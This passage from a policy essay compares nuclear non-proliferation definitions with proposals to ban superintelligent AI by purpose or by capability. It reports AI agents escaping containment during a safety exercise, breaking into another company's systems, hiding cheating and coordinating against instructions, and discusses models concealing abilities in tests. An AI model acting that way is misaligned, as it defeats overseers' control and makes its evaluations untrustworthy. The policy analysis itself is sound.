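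Hafstad recommended two rules for exporting enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to no more than 10 per cent was safe to export in any quantity. Between 10 and 20 per cent, it was safe only if the total held by any one country stayed under a cap, which fell as enrichment rose. Brown and Glaser conclude that he allowed exports above 10 per cent to limit the harm to reactor performance and the increase in cost, and relied on the cap to offset the added risk.

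The cap did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and a single one could use up nearly all of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States gave up the enrichment limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium for research reactors, almost 18 tonnes of it by 1978. When worries about proliferation revived in the late 1970s, American officials started converting those reactors to fuel enriched below 20 per cent, which brought back the old enrichment limit but not the cap.

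By then people had come to treat the number as a fact about uranium. Brown and Glaser quote a 1980 international study that described 20 per cent as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons, though the 1954 memorandum contained no such assurance. National laws have since adopted the number, and each new one that does so makes it harder to change. For instance, *22 U.S.C. § 6324* (2017) defines highly enriched uranium as 20 per cent or more and takes its definition of special fissionable material from the IAEA's Statute.

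### Are the significant quantities too high?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, criticized the significant quantities in a 1995 report. A later NRDC paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeats their argument that the values for direct-use material are not "technically valid or defensible" and that the IAEA should cut those for plutonium and high-enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If that is right, a country could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the amount that inspectors plan to detect.

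According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), the US Department of Energy sets the equivalent figure for its own plutonium at 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. A significant quantity therefore depends on a judgement about who might build the device as well as on physics.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as an amount at which the possibility of a device "cannot be excluded", allowing for material lost during manufacture. Moore notes that people often misdescribe it as the minimum needed for a bomb, or as roughly the amount in one. Moore's defence of the wording is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the NRDC's objection that the possibility begins at much smaller amounts.

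The strongest reason for keeping the numbers is the expense of more inspections. Moore calculates that if the IAEA halved the figure for plutonium, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often to be sure of catching a diversion in time. By the same reasoning, the NRDC's eightfold cut would require far more inspectors. Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded and says that any change would be politically charged, because the members would have to pay for it. He thinks that governments should at least recognise the possible gap in the system and keep reviewing it.

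The figures have stayed in use for decades partly because they are only for planning. The IAEA warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses, and a government that removes 7 kilograms of plutonium from a civil plant to make a weapon still breaks its agreement. If the figures were legal limits, a country could lawfully take any smaller amount, and the NRDC's criticism would be far more serious.

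### Reactor fuel just under the line

The 20 per cent line has become an issue because of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is fuel enriched above the usual 5 per cent but below 20. For decades only research reactors used much of it. Now companies want it for new small power reactors, each of which may need hundreds or thousands of kilograms.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in Science that the upper part of this range is usable in weapons. The five included Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on early American weapons. They note that the 1954 assessment found uranium enriched to 10 per cent safe in any quantity, but considered material between 10 and 20 per cent significant for weapons if a country had enough of it. American domestic security rules later exempted everything below 20 per cent. Kemp and colleagues could not establish why, because the details remain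 classified, but they suggest that the exemption was harmless as long as each reactor held little of the material. Regulators also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have been a greater concern.

That reasoning fails if a single power reactor holds tonnes of HALEU. Kemp and colleagues write that generations of nuclear professionals have mistaken a legal dividing line for a technical threshold, and that Congress has spent billions of dollars on HALEU without an adequate review of the risk. They want the government's weapons laboratories to conduct that review and independent experts to check the result. Based on public information, they would limit power reactor fuel to an enrichment below 10 to 12 per cent, or else guard larger stocks of more enriched fuel as strictly as high-enriched uranium.

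The second option would keep the definition but change its consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American civil nuclear regulator, sorts material into three security categories by risk. HALEU can currently be placed no higher than Category II, the middle one. According to Kemp and colleagues, Category II security is meant to detect a theft early, while Category I security is meant to prevent it. Lyman, one of that group, notes in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) that most new reactor types under development worldwide would need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of the fuel.

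The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 professionals in the field, replied in an open letter. It made several objections:

- Research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years, under inspection, with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it.
- Making a working explosive from reactor fuel would be very difficult, and for some types of fuel impossible.
- Kemp and colleagues had recommended a limit before the review they were calling for had taken place.
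- The United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium alone. Any change should be made internationally, together with the IAEA.

The safety record is real, but it comes mostly from reactors with small amounts of fuel, so it is weak evidence about an industry that ships the material by the tonne. The society's argument about procedure is stronger. A country that moved the line alone would have one definition at home and another in its safeguards agreements, and foreign suppliers could go on selling fuel at 19.75 per cent. The letter also says that the international community settled these definitions through the IAEA after careful study, but Brown and Glaser found that the number began as one country's compromise over exports.

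Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, gave the official answer in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025). She wrote that enrichment is one of several factors, along with the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel. She neither defended the 20 per cent threshold nor offered to lower it. She said that her agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, and that the agency's own evaluations were largely classified. A public report from the Academies does not seem to have appeared.

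Industry has not waited for a review. In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published notice of a licence for TRISO-X to operate a plant making HALEU fuel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Each such plant makes a lower limit more expensive, because the reactors it supplies would need to be redesigned. Kemp and colleagues had urged a quick review for that reason.

### Banning the device whatever it is for

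The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the bomb for most of its members but never defines a nuclear weapon. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The words "other nuclear explosive devices" extend the ban to any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.

This mattered in the 1960s because engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for construction and mining. An American programme called Plowshare blasted a large crater in the Nevada desert in 1962, and its planners considered digging a harbour in Alaska and a new canal through Central America. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions, including some to create a reservoir and seal burning gas wells. If the treaty had banned only weapons, any member could have built nuclear explosives by claiming they were for construction.

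American negotiators argued that no technical difference separated peaceful nuclear explosives from nuclear weapons. A device that can excavate a harbour could destroy one without being modified. Quantity can help to show what a stock of chemicals is for, but it would not help here, because even a single nuclear device kept for a construction project would be a bomb and would give the country that held it a nuclear deterrent.

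Countries also gave up little by accepting the ban, because none depended on nuclear excavation and the treaty offered compensation to those that might want it. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would share any benefits of peaceful explosions with other members while keeping control of the devices. India and Brazil objected during the negotiations that this denied them a technology that others kept. No country ever received such an explosion, and in 2000 the members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the later test-ban treaty.

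The ban is based on what an object does and draws the line at explosion, so it does not cover every military use. A navy may run submarines on nuclear reactors, and the IAEA describes how a country can withdraw material from ordinary inspection for that use. The government must declare that the material will not go into explosives and agree with the agency on the period or circumstances in which inspections will be suspended. This exception is awkward because submarine fuel can be highly enriched uranium, and inspectors would lose sight of it for years.

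The treaty does not define "manufacture" either, and investigators have to consider intentions when they judge an unfinished project. A country could prepare for years without assembling a device. In 1968 William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, told the Senate that manufacture would include building a prototype or making parts that have no use except in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would not count, provided it was under inspection. But he said facts showing that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a device would tend to show a violation.

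### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear experiment. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India had not joined it. The argument was over India's earlier promises to Canada and the United States that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States.

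India said the explosion was peaceful. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept that interpretation, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after the test. But neither country's agreement expressly ruled out a peaceful explosive. Because the rule depended on purpose, India was left to decide whether its own test was allowed.

Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, told an Indian news agency in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful. The following year India tested again and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Both events came more than two decades after the 1974 claim, too late to help anyone judge it at the time.

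Suppliers rewrote their contracts much sooner. According to the IAEA, agreements covering particular items in countries outside the comprehensive system originally prohibited using those items for any military purpose. Since 1975 they have also explicitly ruled out any use related to making a nuclear weapon "or other nuclear explosive device", so the ban applies however a buyer describes its explosive. A group of exporting countries, now known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to the test, and the IAEA has published the group's guidelines since 1978.

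### Two regional treaties

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaties that set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones define what they ban. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American countries opened for signature in 1967, created the first such zone in a populated region. The Treaty of Rarotonga followed in the South Pacific in 1985.

| | Tlatelolco, 1967 | Rarotonga, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
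| Term defined | Nuclear weapon | Nuclear explosive device |
| What it must be able to do | Release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" | Release nuclear energy, as an explosive device |
| Purpose | Has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes" | Covered "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used" |
| Unfinished devices | Not mentioned | Included when unassembled or partly assembled |
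| Separable missiles and other carriers | Excluded | Excluded |

Both definitions leave out power reactors, which release nuclear energy under control and do not explode. They part over devices with a peaceful use.

The Tlatelolco definition depends on whether a device has features suited to war, not on what its owner intends. In principle, an engineer could judge this by examining the device. But another article of the treaty allows members to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those used in weapons. Argentina and Brazil read this as permission to develop their own devices. The United States and Britain replied that members could not use this permission until somebody invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon, because every existing one had features suited to war.

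The disagreement lasted more than twenty years, during which Argentina and Brazil built up enrichment or reprocessing technology outside comprehensive inspection. It ended with a political decision in 1991, when the two countries renounced nuclear explosives of every kind, reasoning that no technical distinction could yet be made between peaceful and military ones. They set up a joint agency to inspect each other's material, and both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

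The Treaty of Rarotonga avoids the problem by expressly covering nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose. It also covers a device kept in pieces, which a government could claim is not a weapon under the Latin American treaty. The African treaty of 1996 and the Central Asian one of 2006 likewise apply whatever the device's purpose. This is the clearest capability definition in weapons law. It works because its drafters could describe the capability in a few words, since everyone already knew, or thought they knew, what a nuclear explosion was.

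### The undefined word in the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 raised the question of how small a nuclear explosion can be. Its members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The wording copies the partial ban of 1963, which prohibited tests everywhere except underground and also left the term undefined.

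The nuclear powers began the negotiations disagreeing about which explosions to allow. Some wanted to keep very small tests, reportedly with limits ranging from the equivalent of a few kilograms of conventional explosive to a few hundred tonnes. China wanted to exempt peaceful explosions. In August 1995 France and the United States each backed a complete ban, and the American version became known as "zero yield". China dropped its demand in 1996 in return for a clause that lets a future conference consider peaceful explosions, but only by consensus and only if they bring no military benefit.

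Even then the negotiators left the term undefined. The US State Department later told the Senate that a technical definition would have been unnecessary and probably problematic. Negotiators would have had to specify which experiments remained lawful, and governments might then have designed tests to qualify. Western delegations made a similar argument against defining terms in the biological convention.

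According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history from the medical campaign against nuclear weapons, the test-ban talks ended in August 1996 without the unanimity that the negotiating body required. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States, China and Russia are among those missing. *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a 179th country recently ratified the treaty and that the largest nuclear powers' voluntary halt to testing, kept since the 1990s, is now in doubt.

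The nuclear powers still experiment on their weapon materials, and these experiments can involve a little fission. The United States interprets "zero" to mean that the treaty forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction but allows those that stay below that point, which specialists call subcritical. The limit is therefore a physical condition inside a sealed experiment rather than zero energy, and the treaty's text does not mention it. American officials say that the other recognised nuclear powers have accepted the same reading, but no shared document spells it out.

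The American government has accused Russia since 2019 of carrying out experiments that amount to nuclear tests. It went further about China in February 2026, alleging that China had disguised a small explosive test in June 2020. President Trump had already accused both countries of testing, and *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both deny it. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. IPPNW writes that every country that has signed the test ban treaty is complying with it. Some of this is a dispute about facts, but without an agreed definition, two governments could also accept the same facts and disagree about whether a test took place.

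The confusion extends to the United States' own plans. At the end of October 2025, Trump announced that the country would resume testing nuclear weapons. Within days, his energy secretary said the tests would be "noncritical explosions", which are lawful under the American interpretation. The United States had already been conducting subcritical experiments for almost thirty years.

Nuclear tests are hardest to detect at the small yields where the definition is least certain. Instruments around the world can record the shaking from large underground tests, but they may miss the smallest, particularly if the tester muffles them. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test, to help analysts recognise the kind of testing that China is alleged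 to be doing. The zero limit makes every test unlawful, including small ones that outsiders may be unable to detect. A numerical limit would have given analysts a size to look for, but it would also have made every test below it lawful.

If the treaty were in force, members could demand an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. Inspectors would look for radioactive traces and disturbed ground. If an experiment had left almost no such evidence, they would need the records of the government that ran it to tell whether the chain reaction had sustained itself.

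## Should an AI ban turn on purpose or on capability?

The general-purpose criterion does not cover accidents. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not have applied even if it had existed then, because making pesticide is a permitted purpose and preventing leaks is a job for safety regulators.

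Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence also fear an accident with a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Suppose a company trains a very capable system solely to find cancer drugs. Medicine is a permitted purpose under the chemical and biological conventions, so a ban that excused peaceful purposes would excuse this project. But the company's good intentions would not protect anyone if the system turned out to be misaligned and able to overpower people. The owner's purpose is a poor guide to what a misaligned AI will do, even though it is a fair guide to what will happen to a tank of chlorine.

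It would not help to look at the system's goals instead of the company's, since nobody can yet identify those reliably.

Scher and colleagues run into the same difficulty with one of their own precedents, the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. The protocol shows that governments can ban a new weapon before it spreads, but it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They point out that this wording would not stop anyone from making such a system by accident. Article I of their draft therefore bans superintelligence "by any means", along with activities that "materially advance" towards it. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a treaty version of the article with the same two bans. A note there compares the danger of a single superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear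 exchange.

A rule against deliberately pursuing superintelligence would catch companies that advertise that aim. Many AI companies openly aim to surpass people at every cognitive task, and Roll Call quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". But a company caught by the rule could then say it was building a research assistant and continue the same training run.

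Drafters could respond by presuming a forbidden purpose, by making developers justify the type and scale of their systems, or by dropping purpose altogether.

### Presuming the purpose

Under Article II.2(a) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, AI development that breaks the draft's training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article IV, which sets the limits, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to report their plans, use only techniques on an approved list and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

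Suppose that a weather service trains a forecasting model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations without asking permission. The draft treats the service as if it wanted superintelligence, even though no one believes it did. Article II gives the service no way to rebut this assumption, although the draft has a separate process for settling disputes.

The draft keeps very little of a purpose rule. Under the chemical convention, an owner with a permitted purpose and a suitable quantity has a complete defense. The weather service has broken the draft's rule even though its purpose is harmless. In effect, the draft sets a numerical limit with a licensing system but describes it in terms of intent.

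Exceeding the limit is already a breach of Article IV, so the presumption probably matters most for enforcement. The presumption turns a technical breach into a breach of the central promise not to seek superintelligence. Other members could then impose sanctions, or eventually act to disrupt the project, without having to prove intent. Similarly, the IAEA doesn't have to prove intent when nuclear material goes missing "for purposes unknown".

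The presumption applies only to the training limits. If a team found a far more efficient method that needed no more than 10²² operations, its accusers would have to prove that it was seeking superintelligence or breaking the draft's separate restrictions on research.

Governments can agree to such a presumption among themselves, but a criminal court might not accept it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because jurors could have understood the judge's instructions as requiring them to presume intent. A national law could avoid this problem by making the oversized training run an offence regardless of the developer's purpose.

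Purpose does matter in the draft's exemptions. The coalition's technical body may authorise safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, and may let supervised projects exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling. A project with a good purpose can therefore be allowed, but it must get permission first, whereas a water company can buy chlorine without permission from the OPCW.

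### Making developers justify type and scale

The general-purpose criterion also requires types and quantities to fit the permitted purpose, a condition that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Under an AI ban with the same condition, a developer would have to show that the kind of system and the scale of its training fit the stated use.

Take a hypothetical hospital group that wants to predict which experimental drugs will damage the liver. It plans a model with 500 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and 100 billion pieces of data from chemistry databases and patient records. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute at six operations per parameter for each piece of data:

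6 × (5 × 10⁸) × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations

The model would take in a chemical structure and return a risk score. It could not write software or hold a conversation. Training it would use about a thirtieth of the compute that triggers monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues. An inspector could confirm all this from the code and the data, and the hospital group would pass easily.

Now suppose that the group prefers a general language model, which could also read the medical literature, propose experiments and write the software to analyse them. This one has 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text:

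6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 40,000 times as much computing for the same stated purpose. Only a small part of the text concerns medicine, and a system that can write medical software can probably write malicious software too. A regulator would have good grounds to find that both the type and the scale exceed what the job requires, even though the group is sincere.

The hospital group could reasonably reply, however, that general ability helps with medicine, because a model that has absorbed other fields might notice something a specialised one would miss. Testing a gas mask takes a small amount of poison, and using more does not improve the test. But a more capable AI system usually does improve the research, so the legitimate need has no obvious upper limit. If the small model caught 90 of every 100 harmful drugs and the large one caught 94, somebody would have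 to decide whether catching four more was worth the risk, and the chemical and biological conventions offer no method for deciding.

A stricter version would allow only the least general system that does the job adequately. This would write into law a distinction that several campaigners already make. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that ControlAI, a British group, contrasts superintelligence with "specialised AIs" that advance science and medicine. But many of the most widely used AI products are general by design. A chatbot's maker cannot name one use that determines how capable it needs to be, and if regulators accepted "general assistance" as a permitted purpose, it would justify a system of almost any scale.

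Regulators would also have to check a model more than once, because a developer can train it further after it is approved. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for additional training of a finished model.

### Rival definitions of superintelligence

Nuclear treaties ban explosive devices whatever their purpose, and an AI ban could do the same with superintelligence. A system built for medicine would then be as illegal as one built for war. The main proposals take this approach, but they disagree about which capability to ban.

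The Casar-Sanders bill has changed. As described in the sponsors' summary of 3 September 2026, it would cover systems that only match people. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the version introduced on 23 September covers only systems that outperform people. Fortune and Roll Call also describe that version as covering AI that exceeds human cognition.

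Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, offers another definition. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a testing programme under the energy secretary. LegisLetter's guide to the bill, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, describes the systems that the programme would have to assess. ControlAI, which also has a definition, drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

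| Source of the definition | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | "Plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", through superhuman cognitive performance |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | "Match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", at once or after easy modification; or plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
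| Casar-Sanders bill as introduced, described by Stan | Outperform people in most domains or tasks; or plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Hawley bill, described by LegisLetter | Operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control |
| ControlAI, quoted by California Insider | Compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability |

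The definition from Scher and colleagues is the hardest to meet. It excludes a system that could seize control of a country, or kill a billion people, but could not cause human extinction. The word "successfully" is also a problem, because success depends on the defenders as well as the attacker. The same system might meet the definition one year and not the next, after governments had improved their security. No prosecutor could show that a system would have succeeded. In practice, the definition only states what the agreement is meant to prevent, and inspectors would enforce the limits on training and research.

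The wording in Sanders and Casar's summary sets a far lower bar. People in the field usually call a system that equals human reasoning artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep "superintelligence" for something beyond it, but under the summary AGI would count as superintelligence. One argument for drawing the line there is that superintelligence might follow within months or a few years once AGI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before that point for this reason, but they rely on their training limits to do so and keep the two terms separate.

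The summary does not specify which humans a system has to match. The ban would be very different depending on whether the standard is an average adult, a trained specialist or the best person in the world. The summary also covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so a developer's guilt could depend on whether a stranger finds a way to do this after the model's release. And it gives "undermining the U.S. government" as one way of disempowering humanity. A court might read that broadly enough to include a system that ran an effective propaganda campaign, a much less serious harm than human extinction.

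Replacing "match or exceed" with a requirement to outperform people removes much of the overlap with AGI. Requiring superiority in "most" domains, instead of across a "broad range", narrows the bill further. But a court can apply "most" only if it has a list of domains to count. Suppose the list has ten domains and a system outperforms people in five of them, including mathematics. The system is lawful because five is only half. If the regulator then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory, and the same system outperforms people in all three, it leads in seven of twelve domains and its makers face up to 20 years in prison.

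### Finding out too late

An engineer can work out roughly what a nuclear device will do from its design, but nobody can do this for an AI system. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but they write that no one can confidently predict these before training it.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reviews research showing that a model's overall performance improves fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing. Particular abilities are harder to forecast, and some have appeared in large models after smaller ones showed no sign of them. A ban depends much more on particular abilities, such as breaking into a secure network, than on overall performance.

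Developers therefore cannot know in advance whether a project is legal, which is the main thing they need a definition to tell them. Regulators would also find out late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would need to control every use of it as well as any further training. Their draft lets inspectors examine unfinished versions of a model and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. These inspections would help if the abilities emerged gradually, but not if they appeared between two inspections.

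The sponsors of the American bill seem to expect that somebody may build the forbidden system anyway. According to their summary, the new department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". But a system that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity might also stop a government department from destroying it. The department would be safest dealing with systems that had only just passed the bill's threshold.

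### When the test is the danger

Even after training, inspectors would have to find out what the system can do. They cannot directly test whether it is able to destroy humanity, but they can test components of that ability, such as hacking, deception and long-range planning, in a sealed environment. This works only if the system cannot get out of that environment during the tests.

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were looking for answers that would help them complete their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors'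 instructions. Sanders referred to the attack when he announced the bill.

The incident raises two problems for a capability definition. A test that escapes containment can cause the harm it was meant to measure, and a stronger system would presumably cause more. The results also become hard to trust, because if agents cheat, their scores exaggerate what they can do. A system that concealed its abilities would score too low, and a developer facing prison for building something too capable would have little reason to check for concealment.

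One response is to rely on an official's judgement instead of a definition. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were preparing to introduce. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models that the government considered too dangerous, and would require the companies to report incidents and build in a way to switch their systems off. Officials could act on dangers that the bill's drafters had not foreseen. But companies would not know in advance what they were forbidden to build, and the order might come after a system had already escaped.

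### Brilliant at mathematics, weak at office work

Current AI systems have very uneven abilities, so any definition that compares them with people in general is difficult to apply. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. The proof passed a computer check, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The next month, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI.

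That same November, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, averaged 65 per cent when Epoch graded its work by hand against that standard. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

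A prosecutor could argue from the mathematical proofs that these systems exceed human ability, a defence lawyer could argue from Epoch's results that they do not, and both would have good evidence. The proofs show that AI can beat the best specialists at problems where a computer can check the answer. Epoch's results show that success in the hardest mathematics does not carry over to everything an ordinary researcher does, but they are weak evidence about most human occupations because Epoch drew the tasks from its own work.

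Standardised tests would not settle the argument. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work. The law would have to name the tests, and which tests it named might determine the outcome of a case.

Breadth is also an unreliable measure of danger. A system could be far better than any human at hacking, persuasion and biology, and able to do enormous damage, without outperforming people in "most" domains. Wording about destruction or disempowerment covers that danger directly, but inspectors would find that ability the hardest to test. The Casar-Sanders bill covers systems that meet either definition and adds a list of warning traits.

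### Where purpose still matters

Purpose is a much better guide than capability when people misuse AI deliberately, because many dangerous military systems are nowhere near superintelligent. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A ban on superintelligence would cover neither. Similar image-recognition software could help a harbour master manage traffic, so its intended use makes it part of a weapon, as with chlorine.

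Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponisation that combines purpose with capability. It covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to do any of the following:

- Cause physical, digital or psychological harm.
- Create an asymmetric advantage in conflict.
- Materially facilitate either of these.

The wording on intentional employment distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicologist who studies the same poisons with the same software. Gupta and Reddie recognise that intent is hard to prove and that waiting for proof does not prevent an attack, so they add capability as an alternative to intent. A system that can design new pathogens, or find and exploit unknown software flaws, would count as a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended.

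The word "immediate" usefully excludes systems that would become dangerous only after further development, so it is tighter than the "easily be modified" wording in the American summary. But the rest of the definition is very wide. Armies buy most of their equipment to gain an advantage in conflict, and the laws of war permit much of it. Security teams look for software flaws to repair them, and their tools would count because the capability alternative has no exception for defenders. The definition would work better as a guide to what officials should examine than as the wording of a crime.

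Some misuse of AI needs no new definition. Anyone who uses AI to help make a nerve agent for an attack is developing a chemical weapon, and the chemical convention applies whether the design came from a person or a program. In an AI law, purpose could also affect the punishment. A company that secretly set out to build superintelligence deserves a heavier sentence than one that misjudged a training run, even if the ban covers both.

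### What a capability ban would cost

The argument against a ban that ignores purpose is that it would stop much harmless and useful work. Reason objects that the Casar-Sanders bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. That is true, but the same is true of the ban on nuclear explosive devices, and few people would prefer to wait until those devices had caused harm before banning them.

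The comparison with nuclear explosives is weaker here because people might give up much more under a ban on superintelligence. Hardly any country needed nuclear explosives for civil projects such as digging harbours. An AI system that outperformed every scientist might find treatments for diseases that doctors have been unable to treat for centuries, and a capability definition might cover the most valuable systems. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because humanity can build a beneficial system later, when it knows how to do so safely, but cannot recover from extinction. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. People who put the chance at one in a million could accept this reasoning and still oppose the ban, particularly if they have a disease that needs treatment soon.

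Much of the burden would also fall on systems that are not dangerous. Because nobody can predict capabilities, cautious drafters set the legal limit well below the level they fear. Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. According to Stan, the American bill would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the new department is fully staffed and has written clear rules. This would include the hospital group's general model. The sponsors describe the pause as temporary, but it could last for years if a president left the department's posts empty.

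Exemptions would reduce the damage, but not equally for everyone. Gupta and Reddie observe that large companies can afford the reporting and secure facilities needed under American AI controls, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. An AI ban with a licensing system would probably have the same effect. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body would decide which activities were safe enough to exempt, and the United States and China could each veto the decision. Either country could therefore block an exemption for a Brazilian hospital with a promising medical model, even if Brazil's government had no doubts about the project.

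## Could controlled AI items be listed in schedules?

A licensing system is less of a burden when people can look up whether they need a licence. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention let a plant manager do that. An AI agreement could have schedules too, if its drafters could decide whether to list named models, capabilities, training methods, areas of research, hardware or some combination of these.

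Several things make the chemical schedules usable. A compound is the same whoever makes it, and competent laboratories testing the same sample will normally agree on what it is. The diplomats who wrote the schedules had decades of records showing which chemicals armies had made and used. They also knew industry's approximate need for each chemical, so they could save the strictest rules for those with little civil use. None of the candidates for an AI list has all of these advantages.

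### Named models

The simplest list would name particular models, such as DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that this Chinese model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit in their draft. DeepSeek published the model's internal numbers in January 2025, and anyone can download them. Software can reduce the downloaded file to a short digital fingerprint. Any two laboratories with the same file will get the same fingerprint, which makes this test at least as exact as any chemical test.

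But the fingerprint changes if somebody alters a single number in the model, and the altered model works as well as before. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers, a method called distillation. In May it released an updated R1. A list that named only the January version of R1 would have missed all seven other models.

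A family entry, like those in the chemical schedules, could cover R1 and everything derived from it. Inspectors could often recognise a lightly altered copy because most of its weights would be close to R1's. A distilled model doesn't share R1's weights, so inspectors would need the developer's training records to identify it, and a developer breaking the rules would have little reason to keep them.

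Governments can also list only models that already exist. They tolerated this problem with Novichoks because each attack harmed a few people and the purpose rule already covered the poison. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that the first such system could kill everyone.

### Capabilities

A list of capabilities would more closely match what people fear, and it could cover models that nobody has built yet. But it would be hard to get two laboratories to agree on the result of a test.

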